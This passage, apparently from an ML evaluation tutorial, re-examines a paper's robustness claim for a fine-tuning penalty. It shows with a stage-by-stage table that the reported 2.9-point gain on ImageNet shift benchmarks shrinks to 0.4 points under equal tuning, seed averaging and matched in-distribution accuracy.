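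6. **Give effective robustness and paired intervals.** Both methods now have the same ID accuracy, so the baseline is the same for both and the gain in effective robustness is also 0.4 points. The interval over the five seeds runs from 0.1 to 0.7. For a typical pair of models, exactly one is right on 6% of the images, which gives a paired interval over images from 0.2 to 0.6.

| Stage | Plain fine-tuning | New penalty | Gain in points |
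|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 58.0% | 60.9% | 2.9 |
| Settings chosen on ImageNet images | 58.0% | 60.3% | 2.3 |
| Baseline retrained with equal tuning | 59.1% | 60.3% | 1.2 |
| Mean of five seeds | 59.1% | 60.2% | 1.1 |
| Both interpolated, equal ID accuracy | 63.6% | 64.0% | 0.4 |

At equal ID accuracy, the penalty's gains are 0.1 points on V2, −0.2 on R, 0.1 on Sketch and 1.6 on A. The penalty therefore helps, but mainly on ImageNet-A and much less than the paper claims. Interpolating the plain models raises their average by 4.5 points without extra training, four times as much as the penalty adds on its own.
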